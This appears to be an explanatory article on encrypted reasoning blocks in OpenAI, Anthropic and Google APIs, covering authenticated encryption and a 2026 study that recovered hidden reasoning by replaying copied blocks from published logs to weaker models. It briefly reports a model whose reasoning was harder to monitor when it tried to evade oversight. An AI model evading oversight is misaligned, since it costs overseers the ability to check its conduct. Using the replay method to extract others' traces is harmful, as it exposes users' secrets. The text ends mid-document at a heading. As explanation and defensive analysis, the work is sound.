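# Encrypted reasoning blocks in AI APIs and how their contents were recovered in 2026

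## How reasoning models, stateless APIs and authenticated encryption work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google try to hide the working notes that their AI models write before they answer, so they encrypt the notes before sending them to customers' software. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues published *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which showed that a weaker model from the same company could be made to write the notes out in plain text. The researchers decoded 315,320 pieces of these notes from logs that developers had posted online, and some contained passwords, access keys and personal details.

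The recovery exploited how freely the companies accepted the encrypted text back, without breaking the cipher. Understanding this weakness requires some background on how reasoning models write, how software calls them and what this kind of encryption does and does not guarantee.

### Reasoning traces

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, the leading companies have trained models to write at some length before they answer, producing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the model uses this trace to restate the question, try an approach, check the result and abandon the approach if it fails. The trace helps because a model produces each new token from all the text before it, so it can build on intermediate results written in the trace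 instead of having to get everything right in a single pass.

OpenAI says a reasoning trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. It bills these tokens as output, even though the customer never sees them.

Reasoning traces also contain much that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues list intermediate hypotheses, tool outputs, user data and secrets present in the session. Some of this is unavoidable. ByteByteGo, a software engineering newsletter, gives the example of a developer asking a coding agent to remove passwords from a program. The agent has to read the passwords to do this, so they can end up in the trace, while the answer may report only that the job is finished. Traces also contain rejected ideas, including wrong guesses and sometimes harmful material that the model considered but left out of its reply.

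Customers usually see a reasoning summary, a short readable account of the trace, instead of the trace itself. Anthropic uses a different model from the one that wrote the trace to produce the summary, and offers no setting that returns the original.

### Requests, tokens and tool loops

Developers reach these models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet. The customer's software, the client, sends a request containing text. The provider, the company that runs the model, feeds that text to the model and returns what the model writes, which ends the exchange. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". This is because training fixes a model's internal numbers, and answering a question does not change them. The text the model receives must therefore include everything about the conversation that it should take into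 account.

A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so the client has to send the earlier conversation again with each new message. To ask a third question, for example, it sends the first two questions and their answers along with the new one. Each request is therefore longer than the last. The customer pays for the resent text as input, and that text must fit, together with the trace and the answer, into the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request. Providers often keep their computations for the beginning of a recently processed text, so that a later request with the same beginning takes less work. This is called prefix caching, and the client must still identify or resend the text when it is used.

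An agent is a model that works on a task with tools such as a file reader, a database or a web search. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short instruction naming the tool and what to do with it, and stops. The client runs the tool and sends a new request with the result added at the end. This tool loop repeats until the model writes a final answer, so one question from a person can turn into dozens or hundreds of requests.

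Suppose a shop manager asks an agent why last night's sales report was too low. In its first trace, the model lists three possible causes: missing data from one branch, a time-zone error, and a filter that removes too many refunds. It decides to test them in that order and makes its first tool call to read the log of the night's data transfers. The log shows that every branch delivered its data.

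If the second request includes the trace, the model can rule out the first possible cause and check the time zone. It queries the database and finds all the late-evening sales under the right date, which rules out the second cause. With its third call, it opens the script that contains the refund filter and finds the mistake there.

Without the trace, the second request contains only the manager's question, a call to read a log, and the log. It doesn't show why the log mattered or which suspects remain. The model has to guess its plan from its actions and make a new list of suspects, which may differ from the old one. It must do this again after the database query and after the third call. It may well reach the same answer, but it has to plan four times, and each time it can forget a suspect or repeat a check. In *Why we built the Responses API*, OpenAI employees Coffey and Mital (2025) compare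 this to a detective who forgets the clues on leaving the room.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measured this repeated work in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when it could not see its earlier reasoning and about 3,600 when it could. In the same experiments, writing a reasoning trace at all mattered more to success than keeping the old ones.

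Discarding a model's reasoning between calls lowers its accuracy by widely varying amounts. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a test in which agents deal with simulated users, solely because its reasoning was kept between calls. That is a vendor's figure for its own product, but several results for other models are close to it. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of 2 to 5% on a test of multi-turn tool calling. In *DeepTool* (2026), which trained a model to solve problems with tools, keeping the reasoning trace raised accuracy on a 2025 mathematics contest from 25.8% to 30.0%. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, describes consistent gains, which were largest in long searches and software engineering, where a plan has to last for many steps.

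Two papers from November 2026 found a much wider spread. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on tasks of two to eight turns, with and without the traces from earlier turns. Deleting those traces lowered one model's success rate by 51.3 percentage points and raised another's by 3.9. Model size did not explain the difference. The researchers kept the traces inside the current tool loop because, they say, providers reject requests without them. The experiment therefore does not cover the case of the sales report.

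*Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping earlier reasoning cut fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points for four models on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, one model, gpt-oss-20b, did better without its earlier reasoning, solving 20 of 88 tasks compared with only 3 when the reasoning was kept. A model given its old plan sometimes just repeats it. According to Anthropic's documentation, keeping earlier reasoning doesn't hurt performance, which may be true of its own models but clearly isn't true of all models. Still, most of the models tested benefit from getting their earlier reasoning back, especially within a tool loop.

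### What a provider can do with the trace

A provider may want to hide its model's reasoning traces but still let the model use them in the next request. A stateless API doesn't store the traces between requests, and there are four broad ways to deal with this.

The provider can drop the trace once the model has answered. This leaves nothing to store or leak, but the model must then start its planning again, with the results just described. Dropping the trace also does not reliably save money, because removing a passage from the middle of a conversation changes the position of everything after it, and the server must process that later text again. Wisznia and colleagues calculated the cost for one set of recorded runs. Dropping the traces cost 1.74 times as much as keeping them if the server could reuse its computations on text the model had written, and 0.34 times as much if it reused nothing.

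Another way is to store the trace on the provider's server and give the client an identifier, a meaningless string that the server can later use to look up the trace. OpenAI offers this and by default saves the stored responses for 30 days. The quality of later answers does not suffer, and the trace never leaves the provider's servers. But the provider has to run a database that serves every conversation of every customer. Storage space is probably the smaller part of that burden, since a trace of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at roughly four bytes per token. A harder problem is that some customers, often those with sensitive data, insist on zero data retention, a setting under which the provider does not store their requests and responses. The provider therefore cannot store traces for these customers.

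The provider can also return the trace as plain text, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does, and let the client send it back with the other messages. The server then doesn't need to store the trace, and customers can read it and remove private data before sharing it. The engineer Sean Goedecke argues that clients lose nothing important by managing their own history instead of having the server store it, and that OpenAI's customers need the newer interface only because the company keeps its traces secret.

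Coffey and Mital mention several reasons for OpenAI's secrecy. A trace may contain false statements, or harmful content that would not appear in a final answer. Competitors could also use traces for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another, because a trace gives their model the whole solution to imitate rather than only its end. Coffey and Mital also quote a safety argument from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company wants to monitor traces for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. Training the model to keep its traces presentable would make them less reliable as evidence, so OpenAI avoids that training and does not want to show users the unpolished traces. Readable traces also create a problem unrelated to secrecy, because a client could edit one before sending it back, and the model would then continue from reasoning that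 it never wrote.

The provider encrypts the reasoning trace with a key that only it holds. It returns the result, an encrypted reasoning block, and asks the client to store it and send it back with the next request. The server then decrypts the block and gives the model the original text. OpenAI calls its version an encrypted reasoning item. Anthropic puts the encrypted text in the signature field of a thinking block. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of the model's thought process, which clients return exactly as they received them.

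| Choice | Storage | Privacy | Secrecy of the trace | Later answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | None | No trace left to leak | Kept | Often worse, sometimes much worse |
| Store it on the server | Provider | Provider holds customer data; conflicts with zero data retention | Kept | Model has its earlier reasoning |
| Return it readable | Client | Customer can inspect and clean it | Lost | Model has its earlier reasoning |
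| Return it encrypted | Client | Customer holds data it can neither read nor clean | Kept while the scheme holds | Model has its earlier reasoning |

Encryption appealed to the providers because it promised to keep reasoning secret and available across requests, as server storage does, without a database. It also worked for customers with zero data retention. The drawback falls mostly on the client, whose session logs, the saved records of an agent's runs, fill with text that nobody on its side can check. Anthropic acknowledges in *Preserved thinking*, a help page on its later changes to the API, that the blocks can contain private information that a person inspecting a transcript will not see.

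Providers also mix these approaches. OpenAI offers both server storage and encrypted blocks, and some of Anthropic's older models use the returned traces within a tool loop but discard them when the user asks something new.

### Authenticated encryption

Encryption turns a readable text, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, by means of a secret key. On its own this does not stop anyone from altering the ciphertext blindly. With many common ciphers, a person who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, without having read either. Authenticated encryption closes this gap. It hides a text and also detects any change to it. In symbols:

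C = Enc(K, N, P, A)

Encrypted reasoning blocks are a slightly odd use of encryption because the sender and recipient are the same. The provider encrypts the trace and later decrypts it, and the client only carries it in between. The key, K, therefore never has to leave the provider's servers.

N is the nonce, a value that the provider uses only once with a given key. It makes two encryptions of the same trace look entirely different. The nonce is not secret, so the provider can send it with the block.

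P is the plaintext, here the reasoning trace.

A is the associated data, which the scheme protects against change but does not hide. Panfilov and colleagues describe blocks with a header that can give the model's name, the block type, a version number and a label for the key, depending on the provider.

The result, C, consists of the encrypted text and a tag, a short check value that depends on all the other parts. When the block comes back, the server uses K to compute the expected tag and compares it with the one it received. If K, N, A or C differs by even one bit from its value at encryption, the server rejects the block and gets no plaintext.

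No provider had published a description of its scheme by July 2026, so the contents of the blocks had to be inferred from outside. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, on Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that the opaque part of a block grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning and that any tampering with it produced an error, both of which would be expected of authenticated encryption.

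### Secrecy, integrity and context

The formula directly guarantees secrecy and integrity. Secrecy means nobody without K can recover P from the block, although the block's length still roughly shows how much the model wrote. Integrity means nobody without K can alter a block, or create a new one, and have the server accept it.

Neither of these shows that a block belongs to the request in which it arrives. If the provider uses one key for all its customers, only including the context in the associated data, A, can guarantee that.

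Suppose a provider uses one key for everyone and puts only a version number and the model's name into A. A developer publishes a session log, and a stranger copies an encrypted reasoning block from it and sends the block unchanged in a new conversation from another account. The server has K, and the request contains N, A and C exactly as the provider first issued them, so the server decrypts the developer's trace and passes it to whatever model the stranger has chosen. The trace is now in the stranger's conversation, even though secrecy and integrity are intact in the narrow cryptographic sense, because the stranger cannot read the block and has not altered it.

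Replay means sending an unaltered encrypted reasoning block in a request other than the one it was made for. In ordinary use, clients also send blocks back, but as part of the conversation they came from.

The countermeasure is binding, which ties a block to its account, conversation or model so that the server rejects it anywhere else. In the example, the provider could add the developer's account number to A. The server must take this number from the login of whoever is making the request. When a stranger sends a copied block, the server then computes the tag with the stranger's number in A, the tag does not match, and decryption fails. If the server instead read the number from the block, the tag would match and the replay would still work. Giving each account its own key K would also block the replay.

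An account number in A does not stop customers from replaying their own blocks in a different conversation or to a different model. To prevent that, A must also include the model's name and something that identifies the conversation. The server must check that the name matches the requested model. To identify the conversation, the provider can use a hash of all the messages before the block, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits one of them.

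Binding a reasoning block more tightly to its original context breaks more legitimate uses. Customers switch models mid-task, and long conversations have to drop old messages to fit the context window. Panfilov and colleagues infer that the providers left their blocks portable for such reasons. This explains why the blocks weren't tied to one model or an exact history better than it explains why they weren't tied to an account, since customers could still have switched models and dropped old messages within the same account. Green had already concluded from tests in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably protecting everyone's reasoning under a single global key. Panfilov and colleagues reached the same view of the providers they tested, and wrote that it was unclear why the envelope held no user or conversation identifier.

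## OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items

OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning traces since September 2024, when it released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Eight months later, it introduced encrypted reasoning blocks for customers who did not want OpenAI to store their data.

### Why OpenAI hides the trace

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, OpenAI said it wanted to check reasoning traces for problems such as manipulation, so it would neither train them to look presentable nor show them to users. Coffey and Mital later quoted this monitoring argument. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, but did not explain either. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer to make up for some of them.

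By 2026 the competitive reason had become the most prominent. In its current reasoning guide, OpenAI counts its newer limits on reusing reasoning among its "safeguards against distillation". Semafor reported in July 2026 that OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to look for signs of distillation, including attempts to extract reasoning. The company had described these checks to Congress in February.

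OpenAI's reluctance to show users the untrained traces rests on the monitoring argument, which has become weaker because it assumed that people could read and trust the trace. According to TNW (2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in early September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI calls this an open research priority. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) described Astra as doing more of its thinking beyond human oversight. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Monitoring still matters to the company, but keeping traces free of training pressure achieves less if they are hard to follow.

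The user-experience reason is easier to understand now than it was in 2024. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* warns that on long tasks the model can carry shorthand from its reasoning into its final answer. It suggests telling the model to write the answer anew for the reader, without copying or closely paraphrasing its reasoning. Most customers would probably find the full trace hard to read.

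### Stored and client-carried conversations

OpenAI released the Responses API in March 2025 and recommends it over Chat Completions, an older interface that drops the model's reasoning between requests. The Responses API returns a list of items, such as reasoning, tool calls and messages, in the order the model produced them. Either OpenAI or the developer can keep these items so that the conversation can continue.

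OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, so the client needs to send only its new message and the identifier of the previous response. A developer who needs the data for longer can attach the responses to a conversation object, which has no such limit. OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in the chain again with each request.

The developer can also turn storage off and let the client carry the conversation, with the reasoning in encrypted blocks.

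The second mode is more work for the developer, whose software has to preserve a growing list of items in the right order, including some it cannot read. Goedecke guesses in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces* that OpenAI found this too awkward to offer as the main way of using its models.

For a time, developers also had to choose between the modes in advance. *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that the API would not return encrypted reasoning for stored responses. The poster wanted to move conversations between projects and resume them after 30 days, which required a copy of the reasoning that did not depend on OpenAI's storage.

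### Customers under zero data retention

Most customers can choose the stored mode, but those under zero data retention cannot, so OpenAI made encrypted blocks for them. OpenAI introduced the blocks on May 21, 2025, in *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), and said that customers eligible for zero data retention could now reuse reasoning across requests without OpenAI storing any of it. It gave o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models of the time, as examples of models that would benefit.

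OpenAI normally keeps customer data to continue conversations, as described above, and to detect abuse. Its abuse logs can contain prompts and responses, and are kept for up to 30 days. Developers who only turn storage off are still subject to this logging, while zero data retention also keeps their content out of the abuse logs. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and they become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

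When the setting is on, the Responses API treats storage as off even if a request turns it on. The client can then preserve the model's reasoning only by keeping the encrypted blocks itself. For tasks that take more than one turn, *Using GPT-6.2* tells these customers to send back the earlier output items in order, including the encrypted reasoning.

Zero data retention has some exceptions. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate computations on its processors' local storage for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work. When a request runs in the background, OpenAI stores response data on disk for about ten minutes so that the client can collect the result. It also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Finally, it reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice.

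The setting also does not prevent OpenAI from reading the reasoning, since the company holds the key. Zero data retention is OpenAI's promise to limit what it keeps afterwards, and the encryption does not enforce that promise.

### The life of a block

To see what happens to a block, suppose that the agent investigating the sales report runs on an OpenAI model and that the shop has zero data retention.

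After receiving the manager's question, the model writes a trace with its three suspects, followed by a call to read the log of the night's data transfers. The server encrypts the trace and returns a reasoning item and the tool call. The reasoning item contains the encrypted block and, if the client asked for one, a reasoning summary. OpenAI doesn't store either item.

The client adds both items to its history, and to the session log if it keeps one. It then reads the transfer log and sends a second request with the manager's question, the reasoning item, the tool call and the contents of the transfer log.

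The order matters because the client is rebuilding the text the model had before it stopped. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* allowed developers to trim older parts of a conversation but told them to return everything since the user's last message unchanged. It also required the client to ask for encrypted reasoning in each request. The current guide says the server includes it by default when storage is off, so a developer may now accumulate encrypted blocks without requesting them.

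The server checks the block, decrypts it in memory and puts the trace back into the model's context. The context then includes the model's reason for requesting the log and the remaining suspects. The model writes a second trace and a second tool call, and the server encrypts the new trace as a separate block. When the response is complete, the server discards the plaintext, except for anything left in the temporary cache.

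The first block is still needed, however, because the client resends the whole history with each request. The third request contains two blocks and the fourth contains three, so in an investigation that takes four requests, the server decrypts the first block three times. If the client loses that block, the server has no copy of it.

The manager may then ask the agent to repair the filter, which starts a new turn. Whether the agent uses its earlier reasoning depends on the model. By default, models released before GPT-5.6 use only the reasoning from the current turn. The client can still send the old blocks, but the server leaves them out of the model's context. GPT-5.6 models also use reasoning from earlier turns unless the developer turns this off, which can make sense in a long task because old reasoning takes up room in the context window.

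A block also stops being useful if the customer switches to a different model family. For example, GPT-5.6 cannot use reasoning from GPT-5.5, and the server omits it. OpenAI later added stricter conditions to prevent replay.

OpenAI holds the plaintext only briefly, but the client's copy of the encrypted block lasts as long as the customer keeps the history or log containing it.

### Measured gains from keeping the reasoning

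The 5% gain for GPT-5 that Coffey and Mital reported may come from the same experiment as a result in OpenAI's prompting guide for the model. According to The Decoder, the guide reports that the score on one part of the same benchmark rose from 73.9% to 78.2% after a switch from Chat Completions to the Responses API with the earlier reasoning passed along. That is a fairly modest rise of 4.3 percentage points, or almost 6% of the original score. Coffey and Mital also say that in internal tests the Responses API made 40 to 80% better use of cached computations than Chat Completions, which lowers cost and waiting time.

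A later experiment produced a much larger gain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests on unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games, in which an agent has to work out the rules by playing. The benchmark's official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

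OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and, rather than dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

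The headline figures combine the two changes, so they do not show how much of the gain came from preserving the reasoning alone. After making only the first change, OpenAI noticed that the model spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and was better at learning and sticking to a strategy. The preserved reasoning therefore probably contributed a good deal. A puzzle game is an unusually favorable case, though, since every move is a separate request and almost everything worth knowing has to be discovered during play. Discarding the reasoning does less harm in a customer-service task, where the rules are given at the start.

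The experiment used OpenAI's stored mode. Encrypted blocks should bring the same benefit from preserved reasoning if the client returns all of them, since they restore the same traces to the model's context. *Using GPT-6.2* similarly says that losing them can make the answers worse and that the model may use more tokens repeating earlier work.

### What the customer sees and pays for

OpenAI gives the customer two readable pieces of information about a trace. One is a summary, which the client has to request. For some of the latest models, OpenAI may first require the customer's organization to verify its identity. OpenAI added summaries to the API in 2025 at no extra charge, and said they would help developers debug and audit their software.

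In an example from the reasoning guide, a model asked for the capital of France returns a short first-person summary in which it considers adding a hint of the city's charm and decides to give a direct answer. The summary gives the developer a rough idea of what the model was doing, but it does not provide the original wording, and the developer cannot check what was left out.

The other piece of information is the number of billed reasoning tokens. In a sample response from the earlier guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer would have been unable to read about 86% of the output they paid for.

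Reasoning counts toward the limit a developer sets on response length, so the model may reach that limit before it writes anything visible. The developer still pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

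## Anthropic's signed thinking blocks

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could write a long reasoning trace before answering. Anthropic let customers read the trace, whereas OpenAI hid its models' traces. Three months later Anthropic switched to summaries and began sending the full trace in encrypted form, in a field it still calls a signature.

### From visible reasoning to summaries

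Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 24, 2025) gives three reasons for showing the trace "in raw form". Users could check the model's answers more easily. Researchers could look for contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answers, which had already helped them identify possible deception. Anthropic's staff also found the traces interesting to read.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had left its model's reasoning traces unpolished. It had not applied its usual character training to them, but it showed them to users, with a warning that the text would sound more detached than Claude's answers and would sometimes be wrong.

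Anthropic had doubts about making the trace visible from the start. Its research suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of their traces, so reading a trace could not establish that a model was safe. Attackers might also study the traces to find better ways around Claude's safeguards. A more speculative concern was that a model might learn to hide some thoughts if it learned during training that they would be displayed. Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show traces for later models.

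Even then, Anthropic encrypted some of the reasoning. If a trace contained potentially harmful material on a subject such as cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, the customer saw a notice that the rest was unavailable, but the model could still use the hidden part to reach a harmless answer. Anthropic expected to do this rarely. It was doing so three months before OpenAI introduced its encrypted reasoning items.

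Anthropic extended encryption to whole traces on May 22, 2025, one day after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the new Claude 4 models returned a summary by default, with the full reasoning encrypted in the signature field. The change hid fairly little at first. In *Claude 4*, its announcement of the models, Anthropic said that a smaller model condensed long traces, but only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to show in full. Customers who wanted the raw text could ask the sales team about a "Developer Mode".

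Anthropic at first explained the change only briefly in public. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quoted a statement that it would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models". The developer documentation said that summaries prevented misuse, but didn't specify what kind. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* reported that a draft of Anthropic's blog post also mentioned protecting "competitive advantages". Anthropic now says on its help page that it encrypts thinking blocks to prevent distillation, which was probably part of what it meant by misuse in 2025.

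On March 16, 2026, Anthropic began letting developers omit the reasoning summaries so that answers would start arriving sooner. Customers still paid for all the reasoning. Omitting the summary became the default with Opus 4.7 on April 16, leaving the field empty unless a developer requests a summary. Less than fourteen months earlier, the default had been to return the full trace.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and stated that it never returns the raw trace. It also began refusing some requests meant to make the model repeat its reasoning in its answer, citing the ban on reverse engineering in its terms of service.

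Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 and does not offer the model under zero data retention. OpenAI's original reason for encrypted blocks therefore doesn't explain why Fable's customers have to store the model's reasoning. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic's clients were already built to resend the whole conversation with each request.

### The parts of a thinking block

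An ordinary thinking block has a signature and a readable field, which contains a summary or is empty. The summary is useful only to people, because the reasoning model never receives it. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models, the summary's first few lines are more detailed, which Anthropic says helps developers improve their prompts.

The signature holds the encrypted trace, and the server restores the model's reasoning from the signature alone. If the client writes text into an empty readable field, the server ignores that text.

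Some newer models also write progress updates between tool calls. For example, the agent investigating the sales report might tell the manager that every branch has delivered its data and that it will check the time zone next. Each update comes in its own signed thinking block. If the developer has asked for readable text, that text is again a summary. The model gets the full update back when the client returns the block.

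A redacted thinking block is a separate type of block, with encrypted data and no readable field. Anthropic returns one when it withholds part of the reasoning for safety, as it did with the harmful passages in 2025. In a log, it looks much like an ordinary thinking block whose summary is missing, but a program that looks only for ordinary blocks will silently discard it, and the server may then reject the program's next request.

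### Why the signature contains the text

The name "signature" made more sense when customers could read the reasoning trace. The client received the trace as plain text and had to send it back during tool use, so it could have edited the text before returning it. The signature let the server check that Claude had written the text. The signature didn't need to contain the trace, because the readable field already did.

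With Claude 4, the readable field might contain only a summary, which was not enough for the model to continue from. The client also had to store and return the full trace, which was encrypted in the signature field. Anthropic probably reused this field because existing software already treated the signature as a meaningless string and returned it untouched, so the software could store encrypted traces without any changes. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a developer guide from mid-2025, said that the data format was the same for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The most visible difference was that signatures became much longer.

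The signature field can still be used to detect changes, because authenticated encryption detects them too. This differs from a digital signature in the strict sense, which anyone with the right public key can check. Green examined a 64-byte part of Anthropic's blocks that might have been such a signature and concluded that it apparently was not. He also found that the protected parts of a block were tied together, so replacing one with the corresponding part of another block caused an error.

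### Rules for returning blocks

If the shop's agent runs on Claude, Anthropic treats the whole investigation, from the manager's question to the final answer, as one model turn, however many tools the agent uses. Until that turn ends, the client must return every thinking block unaltered, together with the tool call that followed it. The client may not edit, reorder or drop any of the consecutive thinking blocks in the model's latest message.

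After the final answer, the client can leave out old reasoning, but it cannot remove a block between two that it keeps. Anthropic recommends returning everything and letting the server select what the model needs. Opus models since 4.5, Sonnet models since 4.6 and all the Fable models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn, and Anthropic bills it as input. Older Opus and Sonnet models use only the reasoning from the current turn. If the manager then asks for the filter to be repaired, Opus 4.5 still has its reasoning from the investigation, while Sonnet 4.5 does not. Since October 2025, developers have been able to change how much old reasoning the model keeps.

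Switching models has less predictable effects, because each model can read blocks only from certain others. Under the current rules, switching from Fable 5.1 to the cheaper Opus 5.5 loses the earlier reasoning. The server drops the blocks without returning an error or charging for them, so the agent carries on but may have to work out its plan again. The client still has its copy of the dropped blocks, and Anthropic advises developers to keep sending them, since Fable 5.1 can use them again if the customer switches back. On Anthropic's own API, switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 preserves the earlier reasoning.

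The server is stricter about altered blocks and rejects the whole request with a 400 error, the standard web code for a faulty request. The agent cannot continue until its software fixes the problem. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes two common versions of the error. If the client has edited the readable text or lost a redacted block from the latest message, the server returns an error stating that thinking blocks "cannot be modified". If the client has altered, shortened or emptied the signature, it gets an invalid signature error. Green began his tests after he got a signature error while setting up an agent. Some newer models also return an error if the client has changed an earlier part of the conversation.

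A signature error isn't always the client's fault. On January 23, 2026, customers began getting more of these errors than usual, and Anthropic advised them in *Elevated errors* (2026) not to mix requests between its own API and the Amazon and Google clouds. After the repair, blocks received on one platform during an eight-hour period could still fail on another.

The incident was disruptive because customers could normally move a conversation, including its thinking blocks, between these platforms. Servers on every platform therefore had to be able to decrypt the same blocks. A customer using several platforms has a different account on each, which may help explain why Anthropic did not originally tie blocks to accounts. For some newer models, it has since gotten around this problem by linking accounts that belong to the same organization.

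### Thinking blocks on users' disks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves session logs on the user's computer. On August 25, 2026, a developer who writes as jqit_suwa on Qiita, a Japanese site for programmers, counted the thinking blocks in 91 of these logs. There were 5,419 blocks in 73 of the files, and every block had a signature. The signatures took up 19.6 MB, about 6% of the logs' 315 MB.

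Half the signatures were shorter than about 1,900 characters, but the longest had 318,492. Signatures use four characters for every three bytes of encrypted data. If Anthropic does not compress the traces, the longest would be roughly 40,000 words, and the whole collection would probably exceed two million. The total comes from one developer's computer, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical user's would hold. The developer counted again while writing the article and found 13 more blocks, for a total of 19.7 MB.

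Claude Code saves the logs automatically in a folder under the user's home directory, separate from the project they are working on. It also automatically sends the thinking blocks back to the server, so a person can use it every day without learning that the blocks exist.

In jqit_suwa's logs, the readable field was empty and the reasoning was encrypted in the signature field beside it. Someone reading such a log could easily assume that it contains no reasoning and that the signature is only a code for checking that nothing has changed. Searching the file for a password will not find a copy inside the encrypted text.

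A developer might then upload the logs with a project to a public code repository, or attach one to a bug report. jqit_suwa found that the logs were excluded from version control and that none had been uploaded, but attributed this to luck, because a different folder or different settings on another machine could have changed the result. Other developers had published their logs, and Panfilov and colleagues found passwords and keys in the hidden reasoning.

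Deleting a password from the visible messages is therefore not enough to remove it from a log. Anthropic now tells developers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the point where the information first appears, since the model may have repeated it in any of them.

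## Google's thought signatures

Google calls its encrypted reasoning block a thought signature. "Thoughts" is Google's term for a reasoning trace, and Anthropic also calls its encrypted block a signature. The thought signature lets a Gemini model resume its reasoning after a tool call, and Google compares it to a "save state" in a video game.

Google introduced thought signatures in 2025, at about the time it stopped showing developers the full text of its models' reasoning. They contained encrypted reasoning from the start, whereas Anthropic's signature was first a check on readable text and only later came to contain the reasoning trace.

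### From readable thoughts to summaries

Google first removed readable traces from the API but left them in AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models. In 2025 it replaced them with summaries there too. Developers complained on Google's forum that the detailed thinking process had "vanished", in a thread whose title began *Massive Regression*.

A Google representative replied that developers had a good use for the full traces, and that Google had left them in AI Studio for this reason. In the short term, the representative promised better summaries and said Google would look at how to expose more. In the long term, as models do more of their work while reasoning, including using tools, the representative could easily imagine readable thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems", because people would need to trace what those systems had done.

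The reply also directed developers who relied on thoughts for tool calls to the new signatures. That was reasonable for developers who wanted the model to remember its plan, but it did not help those trying to find out why an agent had made a mistake, because developers cannot read the signatures.

Google says in *Gemini thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, that summaries give insight into the model's reasoning. This explains why it offers summaries, but not why it withholds the rest. Panfilov and colleagues say all three providers hide reasoning to protect intellectual property and limit leaks. Google has since reported attempts to copy Gemini's reasoning, so it was probably already concerned about distillation in 2025.

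Google's API now returns only the answer by default, and adds a summary of the reasoning if the client asks for one. The customer still pays for the full reasoning trace. In a sample response to a logic puzzle, the model used 297 tokens for reasoning and 171 for the answer, so reasoning made up about 63% of the output.

Agent Studio, a similar tool for Google's cloud customers, may be an exception. Google says customers can view "the full thinking process" there, although that phrase could refer loosely to the summary.

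### Where the signature goes

Google divides a conversation into turns and steps. As with Anthropic, a turn runs from the user's message to the final answer. Within a turn, a new step starts each time the client sends back the result of a tool call, which Google calls a function call. The sales report investigation would be one turn of four steps.

Gemini's responses consist of parts, such as a passage of text, an image or a function call. In generateContent, the older of Google's two main interfaces for Gemini, the signature is attached to one of these parts. With Gemini 3 models, the position depends on what the model has done:

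- If the model makes one function call, the signature is on that call.
- If it makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature.
- If it makes several calls one after another, each has its own.
- If it makes no call, the signature is on the last part of the response, provided that the model reasoned at all.

The client has to send the signature back in the same part it arrived in. Google warns developers not to merge a signed part with an unsigned one, because doing so would lose the reasoning's place in the conversation. Developers also cannot merge two signed parts.

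A client that receives an answer in pieces can also lose a signature. The signature may come at the end, in a part with no visible text, so the client has to keep reading until the server reports that the response is finished. Google's official software libraries handle signatures automatically if the developer uses their standard chat history.

### Stricter rules in Gemini 3

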